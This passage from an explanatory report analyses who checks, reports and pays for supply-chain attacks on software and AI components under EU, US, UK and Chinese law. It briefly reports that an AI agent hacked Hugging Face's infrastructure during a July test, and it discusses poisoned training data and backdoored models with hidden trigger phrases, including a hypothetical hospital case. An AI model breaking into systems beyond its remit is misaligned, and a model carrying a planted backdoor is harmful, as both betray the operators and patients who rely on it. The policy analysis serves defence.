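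Keeping attackers out is closer to the weakest-effort case. In March, LiteLLM's own code was sound, but one unpinned tool in its pipeline exposed the token that the attacker used to publish a malicious release. More work by the most careful party can't make up for a weakness like that. A better scanner at PyPI might have found the release sooner, but PyPI had no way to see the token being stolen.

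### The case for many checkers

Some people see having many checkers as a strength. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1999), the programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". If five independent scanners each catch 60% of attacks, an attack has about a 1% chance of getting past all five.

Independent checkers are also useful when an attacker controls the owner's account, as probably happened to LiteLLM in March. Outsiders caught the attack on Microsoft's package while the attacker could still publish under Microsoft's name.

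The calculation fails if the scanners miss the same attacks. On Hugging Face, Protect AI and JFrog each caught a Keras attack that the other did not, but none of the site's scanners supported the Skops format. No number of scanners would have caught the packages that Island found if each scanner tested every package separately.

Making code public helps catch flaws only if people also check it. Lohn recounts how OpenSSL, an encryption tool maintained by a handful of volunteers, contained a serious flaw called Heartbleed for years although anyone could read its code. When the flaw became public in 2014, at least 44 of the 100 most popular websites were vulnerable. Keeping code private is no better protection. Lohn also describes how attackers added a password to the private code of Juniper Networks, a maker of network equipment, and nobody noticed for two years.

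The incidents support having many people look for attacks but making fewer people responsible for the response. Users and security firms have reported attacks within minutes or hours. Some of the longest and most damaging delays came afterward, when Aqua's incomplete clean-up let the attacker return and when Hugging Face left flagged malware online for months.

### Proposals to concentrate the work

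One proposal is for registries to check components before releasing them. The Python Software Foundation plans to use part of Anthropic's money for tools that automatically review every package uploaded to PyPI, instead of waiting for reports. Hopper describes a related proposal that would let maintainers upload a release privately and test it before publishing, which would also give PyPI a chance to scan it. In 2021, Lohn suggested a trusted collection of only the most important AI components, each evaluated for security.

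The main objection to having registries scan uploads is that a single gatekeeper's mistake affects everyone. A false alarm could block a package that thousands of companies need, and an attacker who learns to pass the one check reaches all of them. A registry that opens every upload also exposes itself to attack. The July break-in at Hugging Face began in the software that processed uploaded datasets, as The Decoder's *Hugging Face says an AI agent hacked its infrastructure* explains. These are good reasons to let outside firms keep scanning, but only a weak case against registries scanning as well.

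Paying maintainers and registry staff directly addresses their shortage of time. Alpha-Omega has funded the first full outside security audit of Hex, the Elixir registry, and supports security work at the Rust Foundation. The usual objection is that grants end, and the security consultant John Bambenek argues in a ReversingLabs article that one-time grants don't create lasting security programs.

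A job at PyPI that began with one year of funding from Amazon still exists more than three years later, but the Python Software Foundation had to find a new donor for it. Willison (2026) recalls in *Anthropic invests $1.5 million in the Python Software Foundation* that the foundation also withdrew an application for a US National Science Foundation grant in October 2025. The attack on a package owned by Microsoft shows that money doesn't guarantee safety either.

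Shared incident centers, where members exchange information about attacks, could help with warnings. Banks and hospitals in the United States already have them, and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for one for AI. A center with current contacts at each company might have known, for example, that a machine in the stolen archive belonged to AdsWizz and not to its parent company, SiriusXM.

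However, companies may hesitate to tell competitors about a break-in, and a center can't force anyone to act on a warning. The March attack on LiteLLM came four days after Aqua published its advice about Trivy. Faster sharing would help most at companies with staff ready to respond, and least when the warning goes to a volunteer who reads it after work.

The last proposal is to make whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost responsible for preventing it, an idea the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). For the flaws in Skops, that was clearly its developers, since one correction protected every user who updated. For the October attack on LiteLLM, it was LiteLLM, which could have revoked the exposed key in May.

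Responsibility for the March attack is harder to assign. Aqua could have cancelled all its old credentials at once, and LiteLLM could have pinned its version of Trivy or kept its publishing token away from the scanner. Any of these steps would have cost far less than the attack. A rule that makes one party responsible in advance might therefore give the other less reason to be careful. What the law now requires of each is a separate question.

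The main objection is that the party that can prevent an attack at the lowest cost may have no money. A company that sells software can cover the cost of checks through its prices, but a volunteer can't, and may respond to a new duty by giving up the package, perhaps to a stranger like the one who took over Event-Stream.

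## What laws, standards and contracts require of each party

Most laws now in force require companies to report attacks they already know about, but few require anyone to look for them. Stronger duties to check components start in the European Union in December 2027, but they mostly apply to companies that sell products and don't cover volunteers.

| Date | What starts to apply in the EU |
|---|---|
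| August 2, 2025 | AI Act duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | The European Commission's power to fine those developers |
| September 11, 2026 | Manufacturers' duty to report attacks under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| December 9, 2026 | New product liability rules, for products first supplied after that date |
| December 2, 2027 | AI Act rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring |
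| December 11, 2027 | The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act |
| August 2, 2028 | AI Act rules for high-risk products such as medical devices |

### The AI Act on poisoned data and suppliers

The AI Act puts most of its security duties on the provider of a high-risk system, the company that develops it, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. Article 15 requires such a system to resist outsiders' attempts to change its behavior. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of the training data or of pre-trained components, which would include a downloaded model.

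Article 15 doesn't specify a test or an acceptable error rate. Technical standards should supply some of that detail, but they are late. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the delay is one reason that in July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules, which had been due to start on August 2.

The insurance company's chatbot is probably not high-risk if it only answers customers' questions. It would be high-risk if the company used it to assess risks or set prices for life or health insurance. Even then, the rules would not apply to a system already in use before December 2, 2027 unless the company significantly changed the system's design afterward.

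Article 25 of the EU AI Act covers the supply chain. The European Commission's *Article 25* page lists three ways another company can become the provider: putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then hand over technical documents, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider access for testing, unless it clearly ruled out high-risk use in advance.

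A provider must also have a written agreement with each supplier of a model, tool or service in its high-risk system. The agreement must set out what information and help the supplier will give. The insurance company could use it to get the details about training data that a bill of materials often lacks. But the requirement doesn't apply to people who publish free and open-source tools or components other than general-purpose models. The law only encourages them to publish documentation.

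Another exemption, in Article 2(12), covers whole AI systems released under free and open-source licenses. It doesn't apply if the system is high-risk or falls under the Act's bans or transparency rules.

Providers of high-risk systems will also have to report serious incidents. They will have at most 15 days after learning of an incident, or 10 days if someone died and 2 days if critical infrastructure was seriously disrupted, according to the European Commission's *Article 73* page. A deployer that can't reach the provider within 24 hours must report the incident itself, according to draft guidance described in Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked*. Article 73 appears not to require any reports yet, because the rules that define which systems are high-risk are among those postponed.

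An incident counts as serious only if it has led to harm, such as an injury, serious property damage or a violation of fundamental rights. A provider that finds a backdoor before anyone uses it would not have to report it under this article.

### General-purpose models

The Act already applies to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10<sup>23</sup> calculations to train (*General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*).

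A common estimate is that training takes six calculations per weight for each token of text. By that estimate, the largest model in the 250-document poisoning study, with 13 billion weights and 260 billion tokens, took about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> calculations to train, a fifth of the threshold. Many small models that people download and build on are therefore outside these rules.

Developers above the threshold must document how they trained and tested the model, give useful information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers who release the weights and other details under a free and open-source license are exempt from the first two requirements, but still need the copyright policy and the public summary. If a popular dataset turned out to be poisoned, the summary might help the insurance company work out whether its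 model was trained on that dataset.

Fine-tuning rarely makes a company the provider of a general-purpose model. BDO's *Navigating the AI Act* gives the Commission's threshold for this as a third of the computing used to train the original model. Fine-tuning the 13-billion-weight model on five million tokens of customer conversations would take about 1/52,000 of the computing used to train it originally.

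Developers of the largest models have further duties. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, though the Commission is reviewing that figure. Under Article 55, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the developer must test the model adversarially, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattacks. The open-source exemptions don't apply to these models.

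Article 55 doesn't specifically require a search for backdoors or poisoned data. A developer could do a lot of adversarial testing, such as trying to get dangerous instructions out of a model, without looking for a hidden trigger.

The Act also excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market. This makes it less clear whether the Act applies to OpenAI's July test, since one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was an unreleased prototype. However, Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to address risks from development as well as use, so a regulator could argue that they must control their tests too.

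### Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe security incident. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of it and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited flaw, or within a month of the fuller notification for a severe incident.

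Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* gives an attacker's takeover of a manufacturer's release channel as an example of a severe incident, and the October attack on LiteLLM fits that description. If the Act covers LiteLLM, the early warning was due 24 hours after LiteLLM's staff learned of the malicious release. That deadline fell more than 22 hours after the last registry had removed the release.

So the report comes too late to shorten an attack like that one, but it could help with the clean-up. A manufacturer must also tell affected users, and sometimes all users, about the problem and what they can do. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* gives no fixed deadline for telling users and states only that this happens after the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem.

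The Commission considers a manufacturer aware of an incident once the manufacturer is reasonably certain it happened. A company that never examines its components may never become certain, so the reporting duty alone gives it little reason to examine them.

Manufacturers report through a website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that the site's first version doesn't accept voluntary reports. The three security companies that caught the November attack on Microsoft's agent toolkit therefore couldn't have used the site to warn the authorities.

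From December 11, 2027, manufacturers will also have to take care that components made by others don't compromise their products. Article 13 of the Act extends this duty to free components written by volunteers, and requires manufacturers to report any flaw they find in a component to its maintainer. Article 13 is the closest EU law comes to a general duty to check what goes into a product. National authorities will be able to fine manufacturers up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

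The Act still might not cover the insurance company. Software that people use only through a browser isn't a covered product, according to Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements*. If the company offers the chatbot in a phone app, the app would probably be covered.

### Volunteers, foundations and registries

The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover free and open-source software that nobody makes money from, so a volunteer who publishes a package as a hobby has no duties under it. But a company that gives a package away to sell other services through it can count as a manufacturer.

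The Act has lighter rules for open-source software stewards. Springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* defines a steward as an organization that gives sustained support to particular open-source products meant for commercial use and helps keep them viable. A steward must have a written security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but can't be fined for breaking the Act.

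Stewards must also report exploited flaws and severe incidents, to the extent they are involved in a product's development. This duty starts on December 11, 2027, with the rest of the stewards' rules, though ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) could give the impression that it began in September 2026.

Registries have few duties for the components they host. Under *EU Cyber Resilience Act Recital 20* (Prighter), hosting software in an open repository doesn't by itself count as supplying it to the market. Hosting can be part of a steward's work, so the Python Software Foundation may well be a steward for Python itself. That wouldn't make it responsible for every package on PyPI.

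### Who pays under the new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without showing that the manufacturer was careless. National laws must apply the directive to products first supplied after December 9, 2026. The 1985 rules still cover earlier products.

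A court deciding whether a product is defective has to consider its cybersecurity. The manufacturer can't reduce its liability by pointing out that an outsider, such as a hacker, helped cause the harm. If a defective component caused the harm, the component's manufacturer can be liable as well.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplied it outside any commercial activity. A company that builds such software into its own product is still liable for the whole product, including the open-source part.

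The directive covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It doesn't compensate businesses, so a company whose cloud keys were stolen in the LiteLLM attack couldn't claim under it. It also doesn't cover a leak of private information by itself. An insurance customer whose claims history leaked would normally rely on the EU's data protection law instead.

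It could be very hard for a patient or customer to prove that a model has a backdoor. The directive lets courts order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. Courts can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

In most EU countries, manufacturers can avoid liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A vendor whose model contains a backdoor could argue that no existing test reliably finds backdoors. The claimant could answer that tests have found many simple ones, and that the vendor ran no tests. Courts have yet to decide how this defense applies to model weights.

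### Binding rules and guidance in the United States

The United States has no general law requiring companies to check AI components. The binding rules depend on the industry and the kind of harm.

A 2022 amendment to medical device law requires manufacturers of devices that can connect to the internet to give the Food and Drug Administration a plan for finding and fixing security flaws, and a software bill of materials that includes open-source components. Health privacy rules require hospitals to assess risks to patient data and to notify affected patients within 60 days of discovering a breach. All 50 states also have breach notification laws. These notification requirements apply when personal data leaks, so an attack that only made a model give bad answers might not trigger them.

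The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that make false promises about security, which gives vendors that advertise careful model testing a reason to do it. Vendors face less risk of FTC action if they make no such promises.

Federal agencies can also set conditions for their suppliers. The White House budget office used to require software suppliers to declare that they followed secure development practices, but withdrew the government-wide requirement in January 2026. Each agency now decides what to ask for.

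Most of the detailed advice on AI is voluntary unless a contract or another rule makes it binding. NIST has published secure development practices for generative AI, which include checking training data for signs of poisoning. In May 2025 the National Security Agency, CISA and partner agencies recommended tracking where datasets come from and verifying them with hashes and signatures. Even when such guidance isn't binding, a court might use it as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

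### The British code and Chinese rules

The UK government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI (2025) is voluntary, but it is more specific about models than most laws. Under the code, developers should publish hashes of the model components they release. A company that uses a poorly documented model should record why, assess the risk and add protections. Companies should also repeat the evaluations of any released model they plan to use, instead of relying on the developer's results. ETSI, a European standards body, based its standard EN 304 223 on the code.

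For the insurance company, this would mean testing its downloaded model before fine-tuning it. Repeating ordinary evaluations wouldn't reveal most backdoors, however.

Since August 2023, China has required providers of generative AI services offered to the public to use data and base models from lawful sources and take steps to improve the quality of their training data. A 2024 document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260-003, sets a test in which reviewers read at least 4,000 randomly chosen training items, and at least 96% must be acceptable.

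This test looks for illegal and harmful content and would be nearly useless against a small poisoning attack. For the largest model in the 250-document study, a sample of 4,000 would have less than a 1% chance of including a poisoned document, and the data would still pass if it did include one.

China also requires makers of network products to report security flaws to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them. If the flaw is in a component from another supplier, they must notify that supplier immediately.

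### Licenses, registry terms and vendor contracts

Open-source licenses put the risk on the user. The MIT license, one of the most common, provides software "as is" and disclaims all warranties and liability. The Apache 2.0 license, used for many models, also makes users responsible for deciding whether the software is suitable. Redistributors may sell a warranty under that license, as long as the original developers don't have to pay for it.

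PyPI and Hugging Face also provide their services "as is", so their scans and warnings don't guarantee that a component is safe.

A company that pays a vendor can ask for more. In business software contracts, vendors often promise that the product will work as documented, and many contracts require them to report security incidents within a set time. The contracts also tend to cap the vendor's liability, commonly at about a year's fees. If the insurance company paid $50,000 a year for a component and an attack cost it $2 million, it would bear $1.95 million of the loss under such a cap.

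If these contracts define an incident only as unauthorized access to customer data, a vendor that finds a backdoor in its model might not have to disclose it. The insurance company could ask for notice of any compromised component, the right to test the model, and help replacing it. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms for high-risk systems, which would help small companies that can't afford to negotiate.

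These terms bind only the people who agree to them. In the EU, a manufacturer also can't use a contract to avoid product liability to someone its product injures.

### A backdoored model in a hospital

Suppose a volunteer trains a small language model to read X-ray reports, using a public dataset that an attacker has poisoned. The volunteer doesn't know that the model has a backdoor, and publishes it on Hugging Face for free under the Apache license. A vendor fine-tunes the model and builds it into software that sorts reports by urgency. In January 2027, the vendor sells the software to a large hospital in the EU. The software then puts a report containing the backdoor's trigger phrase at the bottom of the list, and the patient dies.

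| Party | Duty to check | Duty to report | Possible liability to the patient's family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | None | None | Very unlikely |
| Hugging Face | No duty to test the weights | None for the death | Unlikely, unless it knew and didn't act |
| Vendor | Yes, under medical device law | Within 10 days of learning of the death | Likely |
| Hospital | Yes, for the security of its suppliers | Possibly within 24 hours | If it was careless |

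The Cyber Resilience Act and the product liability rules don't apply to the volunteer because the model is free and noncommercial. The AI Act requires little of the volunteer because the model is too small to count as general-purpose. The patient's family never agreed to the license, so its disclaimer wouldn't bind them, but they would have to prove under national law that the volunteer was careless.

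EU law generally protects a host from liability for illegal material its users upload, unless the host learns of it and fails to act. A credible report about the backdoor could therefore pressure Hugging Face to remove the model.

The vendor has the clearest duty. Software that helps doctors decide whom to treat first is normally a medical device, so the vendor must manage its risks, including those to information security. The vendor can't rely on the volunteer to have done this. The AI Act's more specific rules on poisoning won't apply to medical devices until August 2028, and may never apply to the version sold in 2027 if its design doesn't change.

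If the vendor and the hospital both learn on March 1 that the software may have contributed to the death, the vendor must report it to the medical device authority by March 11. The EU cybersecurity law NIS2 requires large hospitals to manage risks from their suppliers. If the attack counts as a significant incident under that law, the hospital must give the authorities an early warning by March 2 and a fuller notification by March 4.

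The Cyber Resilience Act's 24-hour deadline doesn't apply to the vendor, because medical devices are exempt. Even after August 2028, the AI Act would leave reports of deaths involving medical devices to medical device law and require separate reports only for violations of fundamental rights.

None of these reports has to go to Hugging Face, the volunteer or the other people who downloaded the model. The vendor could meet every deadline and fix its own product while other companies kept building on the backdoored original. If the product weren't a medical device, the Cyber Resilience Act would require the vendor to tell the volunteer about the flaw, but only from December 2027.

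The family's strongest claim is against the vendor, which might argue that nobody could have discovered the backdoor. The hospital could be liable under national law if, for example, staff had noticed that urgent reports were in the wrong order and kept using the software. The attacker would be liable too, but might never be found.

### Whether liability would improve checking

Supporters of liability argue that companies don't check enough because other people bear most of the losses from an attack. The US National Cybersecurity Strategy (2023) called for making software companies liable when they fail to take reasonable precautions. It also argued against holding open-source developers responsible when their components end up in commercial products.

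In April 2023 the Python Software Foundation, one of the open-source groups worried about the EU's draft Cyber Resilience Act, warned that the Act could make it responsible for any product containing Python code, even though it earned nothing from those products. It suggested that this risk could make it impossible to keep providing Python and PyPI in Europe. The final Act has a clearer exemption for noncommercial software and lighter rules for open-source stewards, which address much of this concern.

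Companies can still informally pass the work of checking components on to volunteers. In January 2022 Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, published an email from a large company demanding answers within 24 hours about a flaw in Log4j, a package that curl doesn't use. Stenberg offered to answer once the company had bought a support contract. More companies may send such emails when they have to show that they checked their components. Volunteers have no legal duty to reply, but the requests could wear them down. The rules could also lead companies to pay maintainers for the answers.

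In the earlier example of 100 companies, liability could make a vendor check for longer, but the effect is limited by how much the vendor can pay in damages. A company with only its own $10,000 to lose would stop checking after about 23 hours. A vendor that supplied all 100 companies and had to cover their losses would have $1 million at stake and would check for about 69 hours. A small vendor with only $100,000 to lose before going bankrupt would stop at about 46 hours. A volunteer with no money to pay damages might not check at all, or might stop publishing the package.

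The example assumes that more checking finds more attacks, which is more reasonable for malicious code than for backdoors. A vendor might spend 69 hours testing a model's weights and still know little more about whether the model has a backdoor. In that case, liability would give the vendor more reason to choose a model with well-documented origins, or to limit what the model can do. There is little direct evidence yet on whether the EU's rules will have these effects, because the main duties do not apply yet.
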